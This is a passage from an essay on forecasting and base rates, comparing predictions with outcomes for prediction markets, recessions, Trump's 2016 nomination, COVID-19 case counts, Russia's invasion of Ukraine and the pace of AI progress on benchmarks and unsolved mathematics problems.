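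Prediction markets offer a larger record. On Kalshi, a US exchange, a contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 5 cents implies a probability of about 5%. Someone who buys at that price is betting that the true probability is higher. In *Makers or Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied 46,282 contracts traded between 2021 and April 2025. Prices were fairly accurate overall, but people who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their money, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made a small profit.

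According to the line Bürgi and colleagues fitted to the data, a 5-cent contract wins about 3.4% of the time. Moving a forecast from 5% to 10% improves the Brier score on average only if the event happens more than 7.5% of the time, so typical upward departures from very low prices made forecasts worse. Downward departures improved them, but the gains were small. Someone who bet against a 5-cent contract would pay 95 cents and make about 1.7% on average before fees. The bias was weaker in 2025, perhaps because traders had become more sophisticated.

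*Better To Bet On 'No' In Order To Win Money At Kalshi* (Edelstein, 2026) reports Robert Bartlett and Maureen O'Hara's study of 41.6 million Kalshi trades. In markets about whether a particular person or company would do something, traders bought "yes" about 61% of the time, and "yes" won about 32% of the time. The gap suggests that people expect events too readily, but it doesn't prove that they overpaid, because buying "yes" for 25 cents is profitable if it wins 32% of the time.

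Some traders sum up the case for betting on "no" with the slogan "nothing ever happens". Always buying "no" amounts to forecasting no change on every question, which would have been right for 77% of the Good Judgment Project questions that had a clear status quo. But Protos' *This bot only bets 'No' on Polymarket* describes a program that follows this strategy on the prediction market Polymarket and keeps losing its creator money. Prices there already reflect the fact that most dramatic events don't happen. A "no" contract bought for 90 cents earns 10 cents when it wins and loses 90 when it doesn't, so a buyer who is right 88% of the time still loses money.

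Protos also claims that simply betting "no" beats most of Polymarket's users, since 84.1% of 2.5 million accounts have lost money, but a strategy can lose less than most traders do without beating the market price. Polymarket has turned the slogan into a bet that none of several unlikely events will happen, and traders priced "nothing" at 56% for 2026. They could set that price while thinking each event very unlikely, because if there were 11 independent events, each with a 5% chance, the probability that none would happen is 57%.

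Betting against a market price should pay off when a trader knows something others don't. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) examined 435,672 settled markets and found one group, apparently those about the military and defence, in which bets on unlikely outcomes won 52% of the time. In the last twelve hours before these markets closed, more of the long-shot bets won than lost. ACDC treats this as a possible sign of insider trading, though public news in the final hours could explain part of it. A trader who has seen the order for an air strike has evidence as decisive as Meehl's hip cast, but one who has only read the same news as everyone else has little reason to expect better results than the typical buyer of long shots on Kalshi.

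## Departures before elections, wars, pandemics and financial crises

People arguing about base rates usually cite a few events that surprised most forecasters, such as Donald Trump's nomination in 2016, the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. These cases are remembered because the events happened. To learn how often departures from base rates prove right, we also need the cases where forecasters expected something similar and it never came. Economists have left a good record of both, because they forecast growth for dozens of countries every year, whether or not a recession is coming.

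### Recessions

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared forecasts with results in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They defined a recession as any year in which a country's output fell. There were 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, a base rate of 12%. In the table, a recession counts as forecast if the average of private economists' growth forecasts was below zero.

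| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast | Happened | Share that happened | Recessions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 13 | 5 | 38% | 148 |
| October of the year before | 32 | 14 | 44% | 139 |
| April of the same year | 111 | 84 | 76% | 69 |
| October of the same year | 151 | 118 | 78% | 35 |

In April of the year before, economists as a group forecast a recession in only 13 cases, or 1%. Five of the 13 (38%) came true, more than three times the base rate. By the break-even rule, treating each forecast as a probability of up to 65% would have scored better than the base rate, but treating it as a certainty would have scored worse, because 56% of the forecasts would have had to come true to break even. With only 13 forecasts, the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 68%. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast 20 recessions at the same time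 of year, and six happened.

The 148 misses are not as bad as they look, because a growth forecast is a single number. An economist who thinks the risk of recession has risen from 12% to 30% will still normally predict growth. Most of the misses therefore occurred because an uncommon event happened, even though the reference class was sound. Economists could have given useful warnings by publishing their estimates of the risk of recession.

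Economists lowered their forecasts ahead of recessions, but slowly. Forecasts for recession years started out close to those for other years and began to fall below them around the middle of the year before. In the April before a recession year, the average forecast was 5.9 percentage points too high. By April of the recession year, it was still 2.0 points too high. When economists cut a forecast by one point between October and April, they cut it by about another third of a point, on average, by the following October. If they had taken in all the news at once, the first cut would not have predicted the second.

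An and colleagues cautiously favor a lack of information as the reason economists fail to predict recessions. Economists may also avoid calling recessions because a false alarm hurts their reputation more than a correct call helps it. But that can't explain why they missed strong booms too, with forecasts still about 1.5 points too low in December of a boom year.

The 153 recessions are also not fully independent, since 40 of them happened in 2009. The five that economists forecast in April of the year before all came in 2008 or later, and economists missed all 70 of the earlier ones. Some of the five may have been slumps already under way. Greece's output, for example, fell every year from 2008 to 2013, and it is easier to forecast that a slump will continue than that one will begin.

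BNN Bloomberg (2019) reports that by the spring of the year in which the downturn came, the IMF was projecting 111 slumps, fewer than a quarter of those that happened. An and colleagues' figures imply a higher share at that point, 81 of 153, or 53%. The count BNN Bloomberg reports begins in 1988 and includes economies as small as Nauru's, which probably explains much of the gap. Neither count covers people who predict stock-market crashes.

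### Donald Trump's nomination

Trump announced his candidacy on 16 June 2015. On 16 July the political scientist Hans Noel wrote that Trump had "literally no chance", and from 20 July Trump led national polls of Republicans. The Cook Political Report, a newsletter that rates elections, put his chance at "approximately zero percent" that summer. A forecaster who assigns a probability of exactly zero cannot update on any evidence, because prior odds of zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero.

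FiveThirtyEight, Nate Silver's forecasting site, at first gave Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination and compared him to earlier outsiders such as Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann (Morris, 2016, *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*). In a television transcript, Grabien's *Nate Silver*, Silver put the chance at about 5%. In early January 2016 the estimate was 12% or 13%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

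In a post-mortem that May, Silver said his team had put percentages on "subjective odds" instead of using a statistical model, partly because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972 and offers little data. He also said he should have started from 10% to 12%. A discussion prompted by Wang (2016), *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, traces this figure to six or eight comparable candidates, none of whom had won.

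A simple rule reproduces the figure. Suppose that before counting we think every true frequency from 0% to 100% equally likely. After s successes in n cases, the probability of a success in the next case is

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/8, or 12.5%, after no successes in six cases, and 1/10, or 10%, after none in eight. For the rule to give 2%, Silver would have needed 48 comparable candidates who had all lost. His 2% was therefore well below what his own reference class supported.

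Sam Wang, a rival poll analyst, objected that anyone can revise a number afterwards. He thought 10% to 12% was high enough to reduce embarrassment and low enough to stay credible, and doubted that Silver would have revised his estimate if Trump had lost. His complaint about the timing is fair, though forecasters can apply the rule in advance. The choice of cases is a bigger problem. One reader listed Jesse Jackson, Gary Hart and Newt Gingrich among the cases and denied that they resembled Trump. Another pointed out that with about 16 candidates in the race, Silver might have started from one in 16.

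Forecasters at the time could also have used past poll leaders as the reference class, which would have given a very different answer. *Why Trump* (Mayer 2015), which includes poll figures up to 1 January 2016, lists the candidate who led the polls in the December before each of 13 contests from 1980 to 2012.

| Leader's support in December | Leaders | Won the nomination |
|---|---|---|
| 40% or more | 8 | 7 |
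| 34% or less | 5 | 0 |

Trump had 36% on 31 December 2015, and Mayer placed him in an undetermined middle ground. The base rate for all 13 leaders was 54%. Moving from 54% to Silver's 12% or 13% required evidence about eight times as likely to appear for a leader who loses as for one who wins. Trump's unpopularity with party officials may have seemed strong enough evidence, but 13 contests are hardly enough to show whether it was.

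At the New Year, Wang wrote on his site, the Princeton Election Consortium, that polls made Trump the most likely nominee. In earlier contests, the winner had usually ranked first or second in polls nationally and in the first two states to vote, and Trump was the only Republican in the top two in all three. Wang admitted that Trump's unpopularity had made him too pessimistic about Trump's chances in July. He found only one earlier contest, the 2008 Democratic race, in which a candidate had lost a lead as large as Trump's.

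Other writers drew opposite lessons from the same elections. WHYY's *Fear not, Trump will still crash and burn in the ’16 primaries* listed six candidates who had led a year before the election and then faded. Gallup's *Republican Front-Runner One Year Before Presidential Election Almost Always Wins Nomination* had reported the pattern in its title before the 2000 election, and Time's *Here’s Why Donald Trump’s December Poll Numbers Matter* applied it to Trump. Four of WHYY's six examples were Democrats, so limiting the reference class to Republicans made Trump's nomination look more likely.

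### Newcomers who faded

Trump's rise in the polls did not by itself justify a large departure from the base rate. Herman Cain led the Republican field from 20 October to 10 November 2011, then withdrew after accusations of infidelity and sexual harassment. Steve Forbes briefly led in New Hampshire before the 1996 primary and finished fourth. In late September 2015 the three leading Republicans were Trump, Ben Carson and Carly Fiorina, all newcomers to politics, and Carson and Fiorina faded. Counting Jesse Jackson, Mayer names six newcomers who drew real support in recent nomination contests, and only Trump won. One in six is not far above Silver's revised figure, although Mayer's examples may not be a complete list.

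Trump's lead lasted longer than the others'. Cain led for three weeks, while Trump had led for more than five months when Mayer wrote. Commentators had repeatedly predicted that a scandalous remark would finish Trump, but his support had held or risen. Each failed prediction was evidence against the theory that his support was fragile. Penn Today's *Penn-trained ‘Superforecasters’ Outpredict Pundits in 2016 Elections* describes how the superforecaster Jean-Pierre Beugoms reviewed experts' reasons why Trump could not win and concluded that none applied. By late February 2016, Good Authority reports, 350 forecasters in a Good Judgment tournament gave Trump a median chance of 60%, and prediction markets gave him 81%.

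Noel's forecast rested on a different class, contests in which party insiders had settled on a candidate. He had co-written *The Party Decides*, a 2008 book which argued that insiders agree on a candidate before the voting starts and that their choice usually wins. Insiders disliked Trump, so the theory seemed to rule him out. But the contest did not fit this class, because in 2015 insiders had not agreed on anyone else. Jeb Bush, the closest to an early favourite, averaged 15% in the polls, while most earlier Republican favourites had averaged 34% or more.

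The forecast may have contributed to its own failure by reassuring Republican leaders, the opposite of a warning that prevents the disaster it predicts. In *The Party Decides*, a later lecture with the same title as the book, Noel quotes the political scientist Dan Drezner's hypothesis that these leaders read such analyses and concluded that they did not need to stop Trump. A single election is not enough to test this hypothesis.

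In the general election, forecasters departed from a base rate that favoured Trump. Mayer noted that since 1952, a party that had held the White House for eight years had lost the next election in seven of eight cases. He still thought Trump had "very little chance", because 57% of Americans viewed him unfavourably and Hillary Clinton had led him in 25 of 30 national polls. The Good Judgment forecasters gave the Democrats a 75% chance if Trump was the nominee. Trump's win alone is weak evidence against that 75% forecast. But in both contests, forecasters cited his unpopularity as their reason for expecting him to lose, and he won both.

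### COVID-19 case counts

Forecasting sites opened questions about the new coronavirus within weeks of its discovery. Metaculus' *How many human infections of the 2019 novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* (2020) opened on 19 January. Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020) followed on 28 January, when the World Health Organization had reported 2,798 cases. Forecasters were to predict the total as of 20 March.

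On 20 February, superforecasters gave a 3% chance that total COVID-19 cases would exceed 200,000, according to Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020). Two weeks later they saw no reason to revise that forecast, according to the Winton Centre's *New blog*. In early March they gave a 96% chance that the total would be between 100,000 and 200,000. The count had passed 200,000 by 19 March.

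Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020) recorded the reasoning behind the later forecasts. On 13 March, it reported that the superforecasters gave 86% to the range below 200,000 cases and 13% to a higher total. The WHO had counted 125,288 cases on 12 March, about 7,000 more than the day before, after a rise of about 5,000 the previous day. Eurasia Group estimated that the total would reach about 190,000 by 20 March at that rate. This straight-line extrapolation was only about 10,000 below the threshold, and it did not allow for growth in the daily rise. If the daily rise had grown by only 1,000 each day, the total would have passed 200,000 on 19 March. Eurasia Group noted that this could easily happen, which is hard to reconcile with a 13% forecast.

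The forecast of 20 February is easier to defend. Many people compared the new virus with SARS, which killed 774 people in 2002–03 and then stopped spreading. Deaths from the new virus passed 774 by 9 February (Good Judgment Open, 2020), so SARS was already a poor guide to its size. Early growth was also a poor guide. WHO-reported deaths rose from 80 on 27 January to 2,009 on 19 February, doubling about every five days. At that pace there would have been more than 60,000 by 15 March, but the total by then had passed 5,500 (second question, Good Judgment Open, 2020).

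The actual figure fell between the SARS total and the 60,000. These two guides were so far apart that a forecaster in late February should have spread her probability widely, and giving only 3% to everything above 200,000 was too confident. The range of answers in the second question was also too narrow. When the question opened on 21 February, its highest answer for deaths by 1 June was "more than 5,500", and the count reached that level 11 weeks before that date.

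Epidemiologists who modelled the spread of infection were more alarmed. Fortune (2020) reported on 10 February that Adam Kucharski and colleagues were working with an estimate of 500,000 infections in Wuhan, or 5% of the people at risk, when the provincial authorities had counted 16,902 cases in the city. They assumed 5.2 days from infection to symptoms and another 6.1 from symptoms to confirmation, so a confirmed count reflects infections from about 11 days earlier. If infections double every five days, the true total is nearly five times the confirmed count, even if doctors eventually find every case. The estimate depended on its assumptions, but it accounted for a known delay in the official figures.

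Slate Star Codex defends the superforecasters by pointing out that investors also failed to foresee the pandemic, with the stock market reaching a record high on 12 February. The superforecasters' economic forecasts moved slowly as well. In early February they gave a 78% chance that the euro area would have no quarter of shrinking output between July 2019 and the end of 2020. Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020) shows that they had cut this to 51% by 6 March. The euro area's economy shrank sharply that spring. They had moved in the right direction, but only to about even odds after a month of news about the spreading virus, much like the economists who cut their growth forecasts in instalments.

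Most outbreaks do not become pandemics, so a forecaster who treated every one as the next COVID-19 would raise many false alarms. SARS did not become a pandemic, and neither did the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in September 2025. Metaculus lists a forecast by 153 people of about 50 deaths from the Ebola outbreak before 2026, and 45 people had died when officials declared it over in December. The forecast is undated, so some of its accuracy may come from deaths the forecasters already knew about. Estimating how often warnings about outbreaks come true would take many more cases, with a probability recorded for each before anyone knew how far the disease would spread.

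### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia sent forces into a neighbouring country in two of the 22 years before 2022 (Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014), a base rate of roughly 9% a year. It had also massed troops near Ukraine in spring 2021 and then pulled many of them back, so forecasters had a recent example of a build-up that did not lead to an invasion.

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021) opened on 10 December 2021, and 174 people took part. According to its introduction, US intelligence had reported a Russian plan to invade with 175,000 troops as soon as early 2022. US intelligence estimated that 70,000 troops were already at the border, while Ukrainian officials estimated more than 90,000. Russian diplomats denied any plan to invade. An invasion counted only if at least 50,000 Russian troops entered Ukraine.

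Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) gives the dated forecasts of its own community. The last column is the likelihood ratio that would justify each move.

| Date | Chance of invasion in 2022 | Likelihood ratio since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2021 | 35% | |
| 18 January 2022 | 52% | 2.0 |
| 12 February | 65% | 1.7 |
| 19 February | 75% | 1.6 |
| 22 February | 89% | 2.7 |

Russia invaded on 24 February. Both sites ended at 89%.

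Moving from 9% to the December forecast of 35% takes a likelihood ratio of about 5, so forecasters were already treating the intelligence as important, though far from decisive. A government can draw up an invasion plan it never uses, and an intelligence agency can misread one. But the reported plan for 175,000 troops could be checked against the later buildup. On 18 February the US ambassador to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe put the force in and near Ukraine at 169,000 to 190,000, and President Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade. The Metaculus forecast was 75% the next day. By 22 February the combined evidence amounted to a likelihood ratio of about 80 relative to the 9% base rate.

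Metaculus says its forecasts were higher than those of many commentators. People who stayed near 9% in December may have been using a sound reference class, since a single dramatic intelligence report is often wrong or out of date. Staying there in mid-February is harder to defend, because by then an army of about the predicted size had assembled.

### The fall of Kyiv

Forecasters then overestimated how much further events would go. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* and *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (both 2022) record how three forecasts changed after the invasion.

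| Event | 28 February | 14 March | 21 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyiv falls by April | 69% | 14% | 2% |
| Zelensky out of office on 22 April | 63% | 20% | 15% |
| Putin still president the next February | 71% | 80% | 80% |

Kyiv did not fall, and both presidents stayed in office. Just after the invasion, Astral Codex Ten also recorded a 12% chance that Russia would invade another country in 2022. Metaculus' *Will Russia invade any country other than Ukraine in 2022?* resolved as "no". The 12% forecast was only a small error, and the earlier base rate of 9% would have scored only slightly better. The forecasts about Kyiv and Zelensky had much larger errors. At 69%, the Kyiv forecast has a Brier score of 0.48, worse than the 0.25 for a coin toss.

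The forecast that Putin would stay had stood at 85% when the question opened. Some forecasters may have treated one shocking event as evidence that others were likely, as the weaker bail judges did after hearing about a violent crime. They also had better reasons, since a much larger army was advancing on the capital. They quickly corrected themselves, cutting the first forecast from 69% to 14% after Kyiv held out through two weeks of fighting. That change implies a likelihood ratio of about 14 in favour of the city's survival.

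One withdrawal in 2021 and one invasion in 2022 are too few cases to give a general rate for forecasts of war. Calculating one would require records of every comparable build-up, including those that ended without war, and of what forecasters said at the time.

### Testing the evidence against the failures

In each of these cases, the best evidence for the event was a measurement of something already happening, such as a five-month lead in the polls, a rising case count or an army near a border. Forecasters who gave the event too low a probability relied more on the expectation that something would prevent it. The same kinds of evidence have also appeared when no such event followed, and those cases help show how far each kind can be trusted.

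Directly measured growth supports a forecast for the next few weeks better than one for the next few months. On 13 March the COVID-19 question had a week left, and the recent daily figures were enough to show that 200,000 was within reach. A forecast for mid-March based on the deaths reported in January and early February would have been badly wrong. Economists' recession forecasts also did better at short range. Of those made in April of the same year, when a country's output may already be falling, 76% came true, compared with 38% of those made a year earlier.

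Costly preparations are strong evidence of an invasion only if a bluffing government would be unlikely to make them. A government that wants to frighten a neighbour needs its troops to be visible, so a visible army may be almost as likely before a bluff as before an invasion. A bluffing government has less reason to stockpile blood for the wounded. Suppose that 90% of governments about to invade would stockpile blood, and 10% of bluffing governments would. The stockpile then has a likelihood ratio of 9, while troops that both kinds of government are equally likely to send have a ratio of 1. This difference matters more than how much the preparations cost. Russia's build-up near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 was also expensive, but Russia did not invade that spring.

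The forecast that Kyiv would fall is the hardest test for the idea that a process under way will continue. Forecasters could follow the advance from day to day and knew a good deal about the attacking army. But the outcome also depended on how well the defence would hold, and they knew little about that because by 28 February the defenders had been fighting for only a few days. In 2015, Trump's doubters also made an assumption about his opposition, expecting Republican insiders to unite behind a rival, but month after month the insiders did not.

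A forecaster can ask what would have to happen for a process to stop, and whether that has begun. In autumn 2015, she could have checked whether party leaders were endorsing one of Trump's rivals, and in March 2020, whether the daily rise in COVID-19 cases was shrinking. In Ukraine, evidence that Russia's advance had stalled emerged only after the invasion began, and people who changed their forecasts in the first two weeks of March 2022 were responding to it.

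## Forecasts of AI progress checked against results

People who forecast AI progress seldom have a set of similar past cases from which to calculate a base rate. Their outside view is usually that nothing will change or that a trend will continue. A forecast that progress will speed up departs from both. Since 2016, researchers, superforecasters and company executives have made all three kinds of forecast, and enough can now be checked against results to compare them.

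### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had come due. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that occurred.

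| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we multiply the ratios between the two columns, the experts gave the four results about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. That would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better if the results were independent. But all four happened because language models improved faster than people expected, so together they are little more evidence than one result would be.

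Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

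Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extrapolated the current trend. Such rules do well when many questions concern unlikely events that do not happen, or quantities that change slowly, as many of the questions here did. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts. It did not beat trend extrapolation, and it probably beat the no-change rule, though the evidence for this is weak. The no-change rule must have done badly on the four AI results, because the scores rose so much. Accuracy on the 38 questions had no measurable relation to forecasters' estimates of long-run risk.

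### One year of benchmark scores

Benchmark forecasts were also too low outside the tournament. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. In the first year, AI experts and superforecasters both gave very low probabilities to scores as high as those that occurred. In the second year, the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

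People did not underestimate everything about AI, though. An analysis by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their estimates about seven years later and judged them, taken together, "just right". Moving all of them earlier would have made the survey less accurate.

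By the end of 2024, some forecasters had learned to expect rapid gains. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from a survey of 421 people, many of them early in AI careers. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
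|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
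| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

By the midpoint rule that applied to sales planners, the median forecast was more accurate than a forecast of no change on every measure except public concern, where no change was much closer. The margin was narrow on SWE-bench Verified, where the result fell just past the midpoint of 79.9%.

Late news helped people forecast FrontierMath scores. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, when the previous best was 2%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, that score already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast among people who answered before the announcement. People who answered later could start from 24%, and they raised their forecasts sharply.

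Survey respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others but were no more accurate. Respondents who forecast RE-Bench scores between 0.9 and 1.2 tended to rely on past rates of improvement, and the result fell within that range. Those who underestimated Cybench scores often gave reasons why the test was hard instead of extrapolating from past scores. Some also thought companies would be reluctant to publish results suggesting that their models could help hackers.

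### Forecasts for 2026

The fullest comparison for later forecasts is Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which scored forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, executives and Todd himself against 18 months of progress. Todd, a writer, had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he had a reason to look for evidence that others' forecasts were too slow, but he also published his own misses.

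Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's first paper, reported that most of the panel's forecasts predicted much less progress than the leaders of AI companies did. The table lists several forecasts that have come due or that results have already exceeded.

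| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming contests), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

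Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical panellist was less accurate. His median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which now looks too high.

The panel's forecast of AI's "time horizon" went out of date while people were still answering. The evaluation group METR measures how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before an AI system's success rate falls below 80%. On 20 April 2026 the figure was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median expert forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of three hours and six minutes. Todd had forecast six hours, or a doubling about every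 four months, and in October he thought that was on track. One strong model can make the trend look steeper than it is, but the experts' forecast would hold only if the horizon barely grew in the remaining seven months.

Todd's forecasts were mostly too low. He explains that progress on benchmarks had sped up after 2024 and that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster rate would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the two trends. If a forecaster thinks two outcomes equally likely, the midpoint minimizes her expected squared error, even though she knows it will be wrong. His miss is therefore weak evidence that he reasoned badly. He does admit that he was wrong to treat a rise from 2% to 4% as negligible. On a benchmark whose scores grow by a constant ratio, that rise is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

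The superforecasters have since raised their estimates of AI's importance. LEAP asked the same people twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by Nate Silver, on which electricity is an 8. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between them narrowed by about half.

### Unsolved problems in mathematics

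The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems. Todd gives their median estimate as about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute began offering $1 million for each of the seven Millennium problems in 2000, and mathematicians had since solved one.

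Within two years, AI began solving famous problems. It settled the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, in July 2026, Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced results on problems that had been open for decades, in fields from combinatorics to cryptography. AI also solved two Millennium problems, settling the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September and proving the Riemann hypothesis, about prime numbers, in November.

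The researchers' median of 2054 implies about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026, if we assume that the chance was the same every year. Todd himself gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027.

LEAP asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters in August and September 2025 whether AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many who gave low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Most who gave high forecasts either did not discuss base rates or thought that AI made them irrelevant.

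One solution in 25 years is a base rate of 4% a year, which gives a 9% chance of another by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The median expert's forecasts for 2027 and 2030 were therefore about what human mathematicians' record suggests for a solution by anyone, with or without AI. The superforecaster Dan Mayland, interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, thought even this rate was too high, since the problems are about 100 years old on average. Seven problems over a century make 700 problem-years with one solution. At that rate, the chance that anyone solves one of the remaining six by 2030 is about 4%.

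Mayland nevertheless forecast 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. People with low forecasts generally did not mention the statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. The period Hassabis gave ended in July 2026. Two months later, OpenAI, not DeepMind, used AI to solve the problem his team was reportedly working on. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had also predicted the breakthrough, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

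The wording of the question will also affect the scores. Mayland read the Clay Institute's rules and found that the institute must wait at least two years after publication before recognising a solution. The question for 2027 will therefore almost certainly resolve as "no", and his 2% forecast will score well even though AI solved the problem in 2026. If the institute recognises a solution by 2030, the panel's median forecast of 20% for that date will have a Brier score of 0.64, and Mayland's 40% will have a score of 0.36.

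Many of the doubters had argued that contest problems can be solved with known methods, while Millennium problems need new ideas. Todd says he also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making real discoveries. The argument was reasonable, but nobody could test it until AI attempted open problems. Like the people who thought party insiders would stop Trump, these forecasters relied on a barrier whose strength they had not measured.

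Even accurate descriptions of AI's limits went out of date quickly. In August 2026, Anthropic asked an unreleased version of its model Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of the relevant numbers that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* explained that the problem was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. That was a fair account of the result, but a reader who took it as a forecast would have been wrong within three months.

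### The scenario for 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had objected to loose use of the term "outside view", published *AI 2027* with the forecaster Eli Lifland and others. This dated scenario describes how AI might automate coding and then reach superintelligence during 2027. It also includes many smaller predictions, such as those for benchmark scores, company revenues and spending on computing.

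*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) measures how fast events moved compared with the AI 2027 scenario, where a pace of 100% means on schedule. For example, the scenario had a leading company reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

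Across all the measures, they put the pace at about 65% in February 2026 and about 75% in July. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), their August reassessment, gives 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method. Some of that last increase may come from dropping the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks from the list. One of those was a clear miss, since the scenario had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 and the best score was 74.5%.

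The scenario's score also depends on which version of its time horizon graph we use, because the published graph contained an error. Progress has been at 66% of the pace on the published graph and 104% of the pace the model was meant to show. The 66% figure is fairer for judging the forecast, because readers could rely only on the published graph.

Still, the scenario did better than a no-change forecast. If progress covers 75% of the predicted distance, the scenario is off by 25% of that distance and the no-change forecast by 75%. Under the midpoint rule, progress only had to pass 50% for the scenario to be the better forecast. On revenue, even the scenario's forecast was too low. It put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

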